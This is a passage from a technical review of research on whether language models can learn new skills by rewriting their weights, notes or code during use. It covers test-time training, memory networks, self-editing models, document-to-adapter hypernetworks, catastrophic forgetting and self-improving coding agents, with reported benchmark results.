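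With this reward, the generator found geometric sequences by round 256 and Fibonacci sequences by round 512. Random sampling would have taken more than 53,000 rounds on average to find either. The frozen learner could then learn six test tasks from examples in its context. It became almost perfect at reversing strings, looking up paired items and working with a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first removed. On a task that involved adding numbers, it first gave common answers, then copied. After about four examples it got the lower four bits of the sum right, and after about eight it got the upper four right as well. A learner trained on ordinary random programs showed little sign of learning from context.

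This answers one common objection to evidence from language models, that their training text may have described a similar task. The learner was trained on nothing written by people, although some of the generated programs may well have added numbers. Cowsik and colleagues used text and DNA data to choose settings such as the learning rate, but never to train the weights. Their models had fewer than 25 million weights, so it is unclear whether the method would produce anything much more general in a large model.

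In the comparison with random programs, both learners had access to a universal language, but only one became good at learning from context. Even with every possible program available, gradient descent made little progress without a good choice of programs to train on.

### Copying a learner or recognising a task

Algorithm distillation comes closest to Byrnes's thought experiment about imitating a network as it learns Breakout. In 2022 Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind recorded agents learning many versions of a task by trial and error, from their first attempts to skilled play. They trained a transformer to predict each action from a long stretch of the history before it. They then froze its weights and gave it a new version of the task, and its scores still improved from one attempt to the next.

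It is unclear what the transformer learned from the original agent's histories. In one task, an agent moves around a dark room and scores when it reaches a square it cannot see. The original agent learned to go there through many updates to its weights. A transformer could do as well by wandering until it scored and then returning to the same square each time. Its scores would rise, but it would need to learn only the position of the square, because it had already learned in training how such rooms work.

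Laskin and colleagues also found that the transformer could improve faster than the agents it had learned from, so it was not reproducing their updates one by one. The result weakens Byrnes's claim that a frozen imitator cannot keep improving, since this one did improve, but only on tasks for which a short summary of past attempts may be enough. A stronger test would use a task in which no such summary helps and the transformer has to build a skill that none of the recorded agents had.

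### What gradient descent can reach

Goel, Kakade and colleagues (2022), in *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Succinct Learning Algorithms*, proved that a simple kind of network can discover any efficient learning algorithm that has a short description. Their main example is parity, in which each string of bits is labeled 1 if it has an odd number of 1s in certain hidden positions, and 0 otherwise. The learner has to find those positions.

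Algebra makes it easy to find which positions count. Suppose the strings have three bits, and 001 has label 1, 011 has label 0 and 110 has label 1. The first example shows that position 3 counts. The second has 1s in positions 2 and 3, and its label is 0, so position 2 must count too. The third has 1s in positions 1 and 2, and its label is 1, so position 1 does not count. Gradient descent struggles with this task because a guess with even one wrong position is right only half the time on random strings, so correcting some but not all of the wrong positions doesn't lower the loss.

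The network in the proof reuses the same small set of weights across its input and from layer to layer. With the right values, these weights make it run a given learning algorithm. Goel and colleagues choose the values at random, test the network on fresh data, and start again if it does badly. Gradient descent only stores the training examples in the first layer and never changes the weights that encode the algorithm.

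The title might suggest that training discovers the algorithm, but the discovery is luck. The proof guarantees a chance of at least

s^(−cs²)

for each attempt, where s is the size of the algorithm as a Turing machine and c is a constant. If c were 1, an algorithm of size 10 would have a guaranteed chance of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ per attempt. The chance does not shrink as the amount of data grows, which is what the theorem needs, but Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their constants are far too large for practical use. So the proof shows that a short algorithm can have a short description in a network's weights, and gives almost no support to the idea that gradient descent would find it.

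*Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk* (2025), an unfinished post on LessWrong, argues that gradient descent should rarely find algorithms that loop. A transformer uses each layer's weights only once per forward pass, so to repeat an operation ten times in one pass, it needs ten copies of that operation in different layers. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how much changing it would help if every other weight stayed the same. If the copies are useful only together, there is no gradient toward forming any one of them.

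The author dropped the argument after reading that trained transformers can carry out steps of gradient descent on regression examples, but returned to it after deciding that this covered only simplified networks and very particular problems. Commenters on the post said such cases might be easy because attention is already close to a gradient step, so each layer has little to learn, and because training reinforces any step that lowers the loss, even if the other layers do nothing similar. The argument therefore works best for algorithms like the one for parity, where no part lowers the loss until all the parts are in place, and is weak where each repetition of a step lowers the loss further.

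It also matters much less when the loop is outside the network. The MicroPy and SUBLEQ models only had to learn a single step, because software called the same weights repeatedly. Language models already run in such a loop when they write. A commenter made this point too, and the author replied that running a search inside one forward pass is different. That is true, but the interpreter claim doesn't require the whole search to happen in one pass.

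Some recent theory suggests that finding the right program may be harder than finding an interpreter to run it. According to *Fixed Universal Transformers* (2026), a transformer with random weights can almost surely imitate other transformers if someone trains only its embedding, the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers. The random weights then act as the interpreter and the embedding as the program, like the codebook in Lewandowski's random networks.

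### Interpreters from ordinary training

Language models are trained on a great deal of code and explanation, rather than specifically on MicroPy, and their developers usually train them further on conversations and checkable problems. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this training produces an interpreter. It gave 11 models programs in a small version of the language C, together with formal rules for what each symbol does. Some tests swapped the rules, so that "+" meant subtract, "−" meant add and "<" meant greater than. A model that runs the program from the rules should still get the right answer, while one that relies on what it has seen before will answer as if the symbols had their usual meanings.

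The table shows how often three of the strongest models predicted a program's final result. The short programs, written by people, typically had 19 lines. The long ones, made by a random generator, typically had 794.

| Model | Short, usual rules | Short, swapped rules | Long, usual rules | Long, swapped rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 98% | 7–71% | 15–16% | 0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99–100% | 79% | 51–55% | 14–17% |
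| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99–100% | 97–98% | 69% | 26–39% |

(The ranges cover two ways of writing the rules.)

Gemini's result on short programs strongly suggests that the model can follow rules that contradict almost all the code it was trained on. The other two results show how unreliable this ability can be. With swapped rules, QwQ scored 71% in one notation and 7% in the other, although both described the same language.

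Gemini's low scores on the long programs were probably due more to trouble keeping track of a large, tangled program than to errors piling up over many steps. A third set of programs took nearly as many steps to run, typically 180 compared with 190, but had only about 106 lines, and Gemini got 85–87% of those right with swapped rules.

Models also had trouble setting aside the usual meanings of operators. When Thimmaiah and colleagues replaced the operators with unfamiliar letters from an ancient Caucasian script, most models did better than with the swapped operators. One of DeepSeek's models scored 72–77% with the letters and 3–21% with the swaps. Marinov (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, found a similar reliance on familiar rules when models had to judge whether a program was valid under the rules supplied. They did especially badly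 when the rules had been changed.

DeepSeek made its model by training a Qwen network on worked reasoning. Qwen's own version of that network, when asked to reason step by step, scored only 33–56% with the unfamiliar letters. Practice at reasoning therefore seems to have made the network better at following new definitions than predicting text alone had. The practice helped little with the swapped operators, where Qwen's version scored 3–8%. The two versions differ in other ways too, so this comparison is only suggestive.

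A model can reach the right final answer by luck or by a shortcut, so the researchers also asked for a record of every rule applied and every intermediate state. No model got more than 35% of these records completely right, even on the short programs. The test is harsh because a single error fails the whole record, but an interpreter has to be that reliable.

Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler (2026), in *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines*, tested the skill more directly. They asked four models to run 116 randomly generated Turing machines one step at a time, explaining each step. A run ended at the first mistake. Accuracy fell sharply after about 20 steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but fewer than a quarter of its runs were still correct from step 60 onward. Some runs by Gemini and by GPT-5.2 reached the end of a 128-step program.

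These figures understate how accurate the models are at single steps. A model that gets each step right 97.7% of the time will complete 60 steps without error in about a quarter of its runs. That per-step accuracy is very high by the standards of conversation but too low for running a long program. The MicroPy model, with a tiny fraction of the weights, made no errors in over 200,000 steps.

The models also did better when they could see their earlier steps than when they saw only the current tape and the rules. The current tape and rules determine the next step, so a proper interpreter would gain nothing from the history. Lima and colleagues suspect that seeing earlier explanations makes the model more likely to get the next one right. In that case, the model was imitating its own past work as well as applying the rules.

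Poor results with one prompt don't show that a model lacks an interpreter. An automated search by Lewandowski and colleagues eventually made Llama 4 a reliable interpreter, though the search had a checker to point out every mistake. They suggest that training on checkable problems teaches models to do some of this searching themselves as they reason. The models in these tests, including Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) and GPT-5.4 (March 2026), are no longer the strongest, and Lima and colleagues used default settings. Newer models with more time to reason may do considerably better.

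A capable model may also avoid interpreting a program itself. Xu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the source code of MicroPy and asked it to predict 996 steps from their test programs. The model could use tools, so it wrote its own MicroPy simulator in Python and ran that. It matched 72.6% of the steps exactly, and its errors came from differences between the simulator and the real language. The score is weak evidence of what the model's weights can execute, because the model wrote a program for an unfamiliar task and left the execution to a machine that makes almost no copying errors.

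## Experiments with models that change their weights as they run

If reading and writing text cannot replace everything that training does, an AGI would have to keep training while it works. Researchers have built models that do this in several ways. Most of these models are small, and most of the tests measure how well a model predicts or remembers what it has read. Fewer tests measure whether it can solve a kind of problem it couldn't solve before, which matters more for the claim that a general intelligence must reprogram itself.

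### Training on the text being read

In test-time training, the surrounding software applies the usual gradient descent update to some of the weights, with the text that the model is reading as the training data:

W ← W − η∇ℓ(W)

W is the set of weights that can change, ℓ is the loss on the latest stretch of text, and ∇ℓ(W) gives the slope of the loss with respect to each of those weights.

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, call this the inner loop and add an outer loop that chooses the starting weights. Ordinary training produces weights that predict well without further updates, but these may be a poor starting point for the inner loop. The outer loop runs the inner loop over a whole training document, averages the losses along the way, and adjusts the starting weights to lower that average. This requires gradients of gradients, because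 the starting weights affect the gradients used in every inner-loop update.

Suppose a model has one weight, whose best value is 0 for letters and 10 for recipes. A single update on a letter takes the weight to 0, while an update on a recipe moves it only slightly towards 10. Ordinary training would settle on a compromise between 0 and 10. But if training minimizes the loss after one update, the best starting value is 10, because an update on a letter will still take the weight to 0.

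Tandon and colleagues first tried this on a transformer with no attention, which sees only the current token. Updating the weights barely helped when the model started from ordinary ones. When it started from weights learned in the outer loop, it predicted almost as well as a transformer with full attention, at least on texts of 128 tokens.

The main design, TTT-E2E, keeps attention but limits it to the last 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, the software updates the feed-forward networks in the last quarter of the layers, which means about 128 updates for a text of 128,000 tokens. The number of updated layers matters because their weights have to hold whatever the model keeps from earlier text. In a 24-layer model, updating one or three layers did not keep pace with full attention as texts got longer. Updating six did, and updating twelve was hardly any better.

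The largest models had 3 billion weights and trained on 164 billion tokens. Tandon and colleagues compared TTT-E2E with six other designs on books, at context lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. The six were full attention, the 8,000-token window without updates, a mixture of the two, and three designs that compress earlier text into a state of fixed size (Mamba 2, Gated DeltaNet and an older kind of test-time training). At 128,000 tokens, the window without updates made the worst predictions, and adding the updates made its predictions the best. TTT-E2E also read a text of that length 2.7 times as fast as full attention, which compares each new token with all the earlier ones. However, at 8,000 tokens, the length at which developers usually do most of their training, TTT-E2E took 3.4 times as long to train as full attention.

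TTT-E2E was already ahead of full attention in the first 1,000 tokens, before any update, so not all of its advantage comes from learning during use. Tandon and colleagues suggest that it leads early because its starting weights only have to suit the text immediately ahead, and later updates will prepare it for the rest. The updates do explain why it kept its lead over long texts, while a model with the same attention window but no updates fell behind.

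The updates did not help the model recall details. In one set of tests, the model had to find a "needle", such as a number, in 128,000 tokens of unrelated text.

| What the model had to find | Full attention | 8,000-token window, no updates | TTT-E2E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pass key | 99% | 7% | 6% |
| A number | 86% | 5% | 5% |
| A long random identifier | 64% | 5% | 3% |

The window covers about 6% of the text, so a model that finds the needle only when it is in the window would get roughly these scores. The 128 updates stored almost none of the needles. Tandon and colleagues expected this, because compression drops details that seem irrelevant.

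TTT-E2E therefore didn't only store facts, but the tests don't show that it learned a new method either. A model can get better at predicting a novel by picking up its style, characters and frequently used words. The most interesting case for self-reprogramming is when the model writes, because it then trains on its own output after every 1,000 tokens. Tandon and colleagues had it continue book extracts for 8,000 tokens, and another language model predicted these continuations better than those by the full-attention model. They did not test whether such updates improve reasoning, because their models had not had the later training that teaches models to reason at length.

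### Memories that learn from surprise

*Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) attaches a small network to a language model as a memory and updates only that network during use. For each token, fixed tables compute a key k and a value v, as in attention, and the memory M learns to return v when given k. Its loss is the squared difference between M(k) and v. If M(k) is already close to v, the gradient is small and the memory changes little. A large gradient means the token was unexpected. Behrouz and colleagues call this surprise, by analogy with the way people remember events that violate their expectations.

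Two formulas govern each update:

S ← ηS − θ∇ℓ(M)

M ← (1 − α)M + S

S carries some of the recent surprise forward, so the memory keeps changing for a while after a surprising passage. The number α sets how quickly old content fades. The model recomputes η, θ and α for every token.

Suppose the memory is the single number 2, the key is 1, and a token arrives with the value 7. The loss is (2 − 7)² = 25, and its slope is 2 × (2 − 7) = −10. With θ = 0.1, no earlier surprise and no fading, S becomes 1 and the memory moves to 3. If the next token adds no surprise and η is 0.5, S falls to 0.5 and the memory moves to 3.5. If α is 0.01 instead of zero, old content shrinks by 1% with every token and loses half its strength in about 69 tokens, so the model has to keep α very close to zero to remember something for a million tokens.

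Behrouz and colleagues tested Titans with 170 million to 760 million weights and reported that it could find specific pieces of information hidden in texts of more than 2 million tokens more accurately than the designs they compared it with. *Titans Revisited* (2025), a reimplementation, confirmed that the memory recovers some of what a model loses when it reads a text in separate chunks. But it also found that updating the memory while the rest of the model stayed frozen was not enough for meaningful learning at test time. A network that hasn't learned to read from a memory gets little use from it. Titans can record that a certain value goes with a certain key, but what the model does with the value depends mostly on weights that stay fixed.

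In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) object that a transformer has only two speeds of change. Its attention takes in every new token, while its feed-forward weights never change after training. They compare this to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories but cannot form new lasting ones. Their own model, Hope, replaces each feed-forward network with a chain of networks that update on different schedules. One might update every 512 tokens and the next every 2,000. The fast ones adapt quickly but soon overwrite what they learned, while the slow ones keep it longer. These updates happen on schedule whatever the text contains, though a surprising passage produces a larger change.

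Hope, with 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion tokens of training, averaged 58.0% on a set of common-sense tests, compared with 56.8% for Titans and 53.4% for a transformer. It was much worse than the transformer at exact recall. When the models had to find the right item among several with different labels hidden in a text of 16,000 tokens, Hope scored 15% and the transformer 61%. A version of Hope with ordinary attention also scored 61%, so the changing weights did not replace attention on this test, but they did not lower the score when combined with it.

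### A network that rewrites its own update rule

In Titans, fixed tables turn each token into the key and value that the memory should learn. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, removed that fixed part, following an idea that Schmidhuber had published in the early 1990s. Their layer has a single table of weights, W. For each input x, W produces an output y, a key k, a query q and a learning rate β. The layer then looks up what W returns for the query and for the key, and moves the second towards the first:

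W ← W + β(Wq − Wk)kᵀ

(The real layer also squashes some of these numbers into a fixed range.) This is the correction rule for fast weights from earlier in the report, except that W now computes its own corrections.

In the smallest possible case, the input is a single number and W is a column of four numbers, which produce the output y, the key k, the query q and the learning rate β, in that order. Let W be (2, 1, 3, 0.1) and the input be 1. The output is 2, and W changes by 0.1 × (3W − W) × 1 = 0.2W. All four numbers grow by 20%, giving (2.4, 1.2, 3.6, 0.12). This changes what the network outputs and also how it learns, because the new key, query and learning rate determine the next update. If the same input arrives again, W will grow by about 35%.

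Gradient descent trains only the starting values of W. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023) uses the same kind of layer to search for ways of learning one task after another, and describes the starting values as encoding a "seed self-modification algorithm".

Irie and colleagues compared their layer with DeltaNet, a similar design in which fixed weights choose the corrections. Each model saw a few labelled images from five new classes and had to classify another image. With five examples per class on Mini-ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, the self-modifying layer scored 61.4% and DeltaNet 62.7%. In a harder test, the images switched without warning from handwritten characters to photographs. The models did about equally well on the characters, but the self-modifying layer scored 53.3% on the photographs and DeltaNet 50.4%. Being able to change how it learns therefore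 gave the layer a small advantage, but only in the test where the task changed.

Even here, the formula for the update stays fixed. W determines what to write, where and how strongly, but it cannot replace the formula. In the terms of the interpreter claim, the formula is the interpreter and W is a program that edits itself. Any machine that modifies itself needs some fixed process to carry out the modifications, even if that process is only the physics of its chips. The necessity claim therefore cannot require everything to be changeable, and its defenders have to say which parts must be.

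Hope also contains a self-modifying part, in which small networks produce their own keys, training targets, learning rates and rates of fading. Only the table that computes queries stays fixed. When Behrouz and colleagues also fixed the table that computes values, average accuracy on reasoning tests fell from 58.1% to 55.1%.

Hope was also tested on simple formal languages. In one task, the model had to decide whether the number of 1s in a string was odd or even. The transformer scored 46% on one group of strings and 0% on another. Hope, the self-referential matrix and the LSTM were right every time, on this and five other tasks. The LSTM is a recurrent network from 1997 that updates its activations at each step, but its weights do not change during use. The result therefore shows the value of a running state that each new token can transform, but not that a model needs to rewrite its weights.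 A transformer can keep a similar state by writing down the count as it goes.

### A model that writes its own lessons

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called SEAL, in which a model reads a passage and writes notes on some of its implications, as a student might when revising for an exam. Ordinary software then trains a LoRA adapter on the passage and the notes, and the adapted model answers questions without the passage in front of it. Zweiger and colleagues call the notes a self-edit because they determine how the weights will change.

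A second loop teaches the model to write better notes. For each of 50 passages, the model wrote five sets of notes, and the software trained a separate adapter on each set and tested it. The set that led to the best answers became a training example for the note-writing model. After two rounds, the researchers tested the system with Qwen2.5-7B (7 billion weights), first on learning a single passage and then on learning 200 passages together. The table shows how many questions it then answered correctly without seeing the text.

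| What the model trained on | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and its own notes, before note-writing practice | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and its own notes, after practice | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training the model on the bare passage did almost nothing, though it could understand the passage when it was in the context. Byrnes argues that only weight updates can give a model a deep grasp of a new subject, but the kind of update matters. A few steps of gradient descent on a textbook may teach a model less than having the textbook in its context.

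SEAL did acquire a better way of learning, because its notes became more useful with practice. However, it acquired this skill in the outer loop, where the researchers supplied questions with known answers, whereas it learned facts from each new passage. In use, it would usually have no known answers for checking which notes had helped. The practice was also slow, since each set of notes took 30 to 45 seconds to test. Two rounds of 50 passages with five sets each require 500 tests, which take about four to six hours if they run one after another.

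In SEAL, the model writes training data and in some cases chooses settings, but a fixed procedure updates the weights. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any code that changes the system, including its scaffold.

### Turning a document into weights

Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, replace the slow training of an adapter with a second network, called a hypernetwork, whose output is the adapter itself. A LoRA adapter changes a weight table W to

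W + cBA

where c is a scaling number, B is a tall, narrow table and A is a short, wide one. Suppose W has 2,000 rows and 9,000 columns, or 18 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, they contain only 88,000 numbers between them, which is little enough for another network to produce in one go.

To train the hypernetwork, Charakorn and colleagues used two copies of a language model. One copy answers a question with the document in its context, while the other has only the adapter that the hypernetwork made from the document. Training adjusts the hypernetwork until the second copy gives nearly the same probabilities as the first. They trained it on about 3.2 million texts, most with several questions. The trained hypernetwork can turn a new document into an adapter in a single pass, without gradient descent.

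In most of the experiments, a hypernetwork with 309 million weights produced adapters for Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion weights. On short passages from SQuAD, a standard reading test, the adapted model scored 82.5% as high as the same model with the passage in its prompt. Producing an adapter took less than a second, whereas training one on generated questions took more than 100 seconds and gave worse results.

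On longer documents, the adapted model kept about 85% of the reading score on one set of questions but only about half on two others, one of which asked about scientific papers. By this measure, storing a document in the weights still loses some of its information. But the adapted model needed less than 50 megabytes of extra memory to answer a question about a 128,000-token document, while the ordinary model needed more than 12 gigabytes.

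Doc-to-LoRA did far better than TTT-E2E at retrieving a detail hidden in a long text. A separately trained hypernetwork stored a four-digit number almost perfectly from texts of up to 40,000 tokens, although it had trained on texts of at most 256 tokens and Gemma 2 can read only 8,000. But it had trained on the same question that the test asked, so it had learned to store the number. TTT-E2E had no such training. A system that compresses text must select what to keep before it receives the question, whereas attention still has access to the full text when the question arrives.

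*Internalizer* (2026) tested this approach in October with a hypernetwork that writes adapters for DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion weights, twenty times as many as any earlier model used this way. On unseen documents of up to 4,096 tokens, the adapted model's top prediction for the next token was correct 84.9% of the time, about 22 percentage points more than the unadapted model's. The test supplied the correct earlier tokens for each prediction, so one mistake could not cause others. This measures how well the adapted model reproduces a text, and the paper leaves the effect on real tasks to later work.

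### Catastrophic forgetting

A system that keeps changing its weights can damage what it already knows. Catastrophic forgetting is the name for severe damage of this kind, and a model with two weights is enough to show how it happens. Let the output be w · x, with w = (2, 0), and suppose the model has learned that the input (1, 0) should give 2. It then has to learn that (1, 1) should give 6. At present it gives 2, so the error is 4, and a gradient step of size 0.5 changes the weights to

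(2, 0) + 0.5 × 4 × (1, 1) = (4, 2)

The new answer is right, but the old input now gives 4 instead of 2. The model had room for both facts, since the weights (2, 4) would have given both answers correctly, but the update used only the new example. Training on both examples in turn would lead to (2, 4), which is why developers often mix old data into new training. An assistant that learns from its users for years would need to keep a suitable sample of everything it had learned, or protect that knowledge in some other way.

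To protect what the model learned in training, TTT-E2E adds a second feed-forward network that stays fixed to each layer it updates. The model also starts each new text from the same weights, so neither damage nor useful learning can build up from one document to the next. Behrouz and colleagues call this sort of test-time training a form of in-context learning, because the knowledge is lost when the context is removed. A change to the weights can therefore be as temporary as a change to the activations.

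Hope's slower networks can preserve what its faster ones overwrite. Behrouz and colleagues tested this by having models learn to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, from material supplied during the test. When a model with ordinary in-context learning studied one language after the other, its translation quality fell almost to the level it reached from pretraining alone. A version of Hope with three extra levels of memory did nearly as well as a model that had studied each language separately. Translation requires grammar as well as vocabulary, so this result is better evidence of a new skill than passing a needle-in-a-haystack test. However, a sequence of two languages is a very short test of continual learning.

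In another test, researchers taught Llama 3 models to recognise new categories of text in stages, such as 77 kinds of question that a bank's customers might ask. Models with Hope's memory kept more of their accuracy than models using ordinary in-context learning, and more than models with a standard safeguard that slows changes to important weights. The researchers still say that catastrophic forgetting "is not 'solved' in general", because a network with limited capacity must eventually lose some of what it has learned to store something new.

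SEAL has no special protection against forgetting. When Zweiger and colleagues trained it on a series of passages one at a time, its answers about earlier passages gradually got worse, though it did not collapse. Doc-to-LoRA leaves the original weights untouched, so removing an adapter restores the model exactly, but an attached adapter can interfere with the model's existing knowledge. When Charakorn and colleagues made an adapter from the sentence "You are a useful assistant", the model's score on general questions from SQuAD fell from 0.20 to 0.10. An adapter trained in the ordinary way on the same sentence did not lower the score. The researchers suspect that their hypernetwork had learned to treat every question as being about the stored document, because every question in training was.

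### Weight changes that help solve problems

One of SEAL's results is clearly about problem-solving. It used puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), each of which shows a few coloured grids before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Zweiger and colleagues used a Llama model with 1 billion weights. For each puzzle, the model chose how to make extra training examples, for instance by rotating or flipping the grids, and how fast and how long to train on them.

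The researchers tested it on eight puzzles, with five attempts at each. The model solved none of them by reading the examples in its context. With weight updates but no practice at choosing the settings, it succeeded in 20% of attempts, and after practice it succeeded in 72.5%, or 29 out of 40. A configuration designed by people succeeded every time. The researchers had picked puzzles that such a configuration could solve, so these results are weak evidence of how the method would perform on ARC as a whole. But the weight changes did give the model an ability that it could not get from the same examples in context. This comparison favors weight changes most when the model is small, because small models are poor at learning from what they read.

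Generated adapters may also be able to carry instructions. Charakorn and colleagues made an adapter from a SQuAD question instead of the passage, then gave the adapted model the passage without the question. Its replies contained 59% of the words in the correct answers, compared with 19% for an unadapted model given the question but not the passage. This comparison doesn't isolate the adapter's effect, because a model that repeated the passage would also include the answer. The replies were also long and rambling, and only 4% of their words were relevant. The hypernetwork had been trained to store documents, not questions. *vSFT* (2026) lists later projects that turn code repositories and skills for agents into adapters. Its own method updates an agent's weights while it works, in response to spoken-style feedback from a supervisor. People can still read and edit the text, and the hypernetwork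 turns it into weights when the agent needs it, so editing the text becomes a way to change the weights.

The most impressive example of learning during use is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. Given a hard problem, it had a language model write easier versions, then practised on them by trial and error, updating its weights as it went. This made it better at proving similar statements, which is more than storing facts about the problem. But Tandon and colleagues point out that test-time training of this kind resets the model after each problem, so AlphaProof began the next one without what it had just learned.

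Keeping weight updates can help when one task leads into another. Tandon and colleagues describe a robot that kept training on video of its workspace while it handled objects. It improved much more when the researchers did not reset its weights. The robot stayed in one workspace, so what it had just learned was likely to remain useful. A general assistant would also have to decide which lessons to carry into a different job, and a bad lesson is harder to find and remove from its weights than from a notes file.

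## Experiments that keep the weights fixed and change the text or code

A notes file helps a model only if the model writes down something useful and then acts on it at the right time. Researchers have tested both abilities by freezing a model's weights and changing only the text it reads or the software around it.

### A model that keeps its own cheat sheet

Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, gave language models a set of notes to revise as they worked through a series of problems. Given a problem x and notes M, the model writes an answer y. The same model, with different instructions, then acts as a curator and updates the notes:

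y = Gen(x, M)

M ← Cur(M, x, y)

The curator can save a method that seemed to work, correct or delete an old entry, or shorten the notes. It gets no feedback on whether y was right, so it has to judge that itself. In another version, software finds the three most similar earlier problems, and the model uses them to revise its notes before it answers.

The biggest improvement was on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. With 7, 7, 8 and 11, for example, 8 × (7 + 7 − 11) works. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 10% of 100 puzzles without notes and 99% with them. Early in the series it wrote a Python program that tries every possible expression, at most 7,680 per puzzle. It saved the program in its notes and used it for the remaining puzzles. With similar instructions but no notes, it solved 19%, so most of the improvement came from the notes.

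| Task | Model | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | GPT-4o | 10% | 99% |
| Game of 24 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12% | 14% |
| Fill in missing operators, as in 1 ? 2 ? 3 = 6 | both models | 45–50% | 98–100% |
| AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23% | 50% |

GPT-4o could already write the search program, which is only a few lines long, but because of the notes it used the program every time. Claude could presumably have written it too, but it kept doing the arithmetic by hand, and its notes never contained a better method. Smaller models also gained little, because they solved so few problems that their notes filled up with bad advice. A frozen model can reprogram itself through notes, but it has to find a good method at least once and recognise that it is good. Checking a method is easy in the Game of 24 and much harder in GPQA-Diamond,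 a set of graduate-level science questions, though Claude still gained 9 percentage points there. The AIME result, an improvement from 7 correct answers to 15, is less certain because the exam has only 30 questions.

Short notes can also leave out something the model will need. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* has agents work through series of related tasks, such as fixing a succession of bugs in one codebase or playing 120 hands of poker against an opponent with predictable weaknesses. It compares each agent with a copy that loses its memory after every task, and reports the gain as a fraction of the distance to a reference ceiling. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 0.24 with earlier tasks left in its context and 0.18 with a notepad, and GPT-5.4 gained 0.19 and 0.16. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better with the notepad, though both of its gains were below 0.1. So the two models with the larger gains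 did better with the full record than with their own notes, at least while the record fitted in the context.

### An agent that rewrites its own software

Schmidhuber, who designed the early fast-weight networks, also proposed the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the change will help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, because whether a change such as a new tool helps an agent depends on the details of the model and the task. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test of whether the change helps.

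The experiment started with a simple coding agent, a frozen model with Python code that let it run commands and edit files. In each round, a selection program picked an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent read the logs of its test results, proposed a new feature and edited its own code to add it. The new version then took a coding test. It joined the archive if it still ran and could still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent, because a weak version may contain an idea that becomes useful several generations later.

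Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents had given themselves better editing tools, ways of managing long contexts and a step for reviewing proposed solutions. Human engineers also build features like these, so the experiment shows that an agent can find useful improvements to itself, but it doesn't show that an agent can find improvements people would miss.

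The agents improved less when the original agent made all the modifications, which suggests that improved agents were also better at improving themselves. They also improved less without the archive, when each agent could build only on the latest version. The best agent's score will be partly luck, because it was the highest of many and the researchers used the same benchmark to guide the search. But the new features also helped with other models and benchmarks, so luck cannot explain all of the improvement. The Polyglot result is weaker evidence of self-improvement, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote the software while a different model, o3-mini, took the test.

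The model's weights and the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive stayed fixed. The agents also could not change the benchmark that defined improvement. Zhang and colleagues imagine agents that also rewrite their own training code, but did not try this because training a large model is expensive.

Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Position* that most self-improving agents depend too heavily on loops like this one, which people designed and the agent cannot revise. Their example is Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft and saves each new skill as a Python function. Voyager chooses what to learn next but always learns it in the same way. Liu and van der Schaar expect such a procedure to become less suitable as an agent improves or moves to a new field. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), some later systems, including Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can also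 edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

The Darwin Gödel Machine also makes its changes between tests, whereas the necessity claim is about a system that changes while it works. Live-SWE-Agent is closer to such a system. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes how it rewrites its own tools while fixing a software problem.

### A grammar book and an invented legal system

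To test Byrnes's prediction about the textbook, researchers need a subject that the model has not already met in training.

In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues tested language models on Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. They gave the models a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences, then scored the models' translations from 0 to 100 by how closely the wording matched a reference translation. The best model scored 44.7 when translating into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. A person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5 had reached about the level of a human learner.

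Seth Aycock and colleagues found in 2024 that almost all of the benefit came from the translated examples in the grammar book, and very little from its explanations of grammar. The models were using the book mainly as a phrasebook rather than learning the grammar it explains. The researchers also trained a small translation model on the examples, and it did about as well as a language model with the whole book in its context.

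*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test. Experts wrote 500 documents containing knowledge unlikely to be in models' training data, such as the laws of a fictional country, a new programming language or the manual for an invented product. Each document comes with several tasks, 1,899 in all. Without the documents, a model solved less than 1% of the tasks, so success depends on using them.

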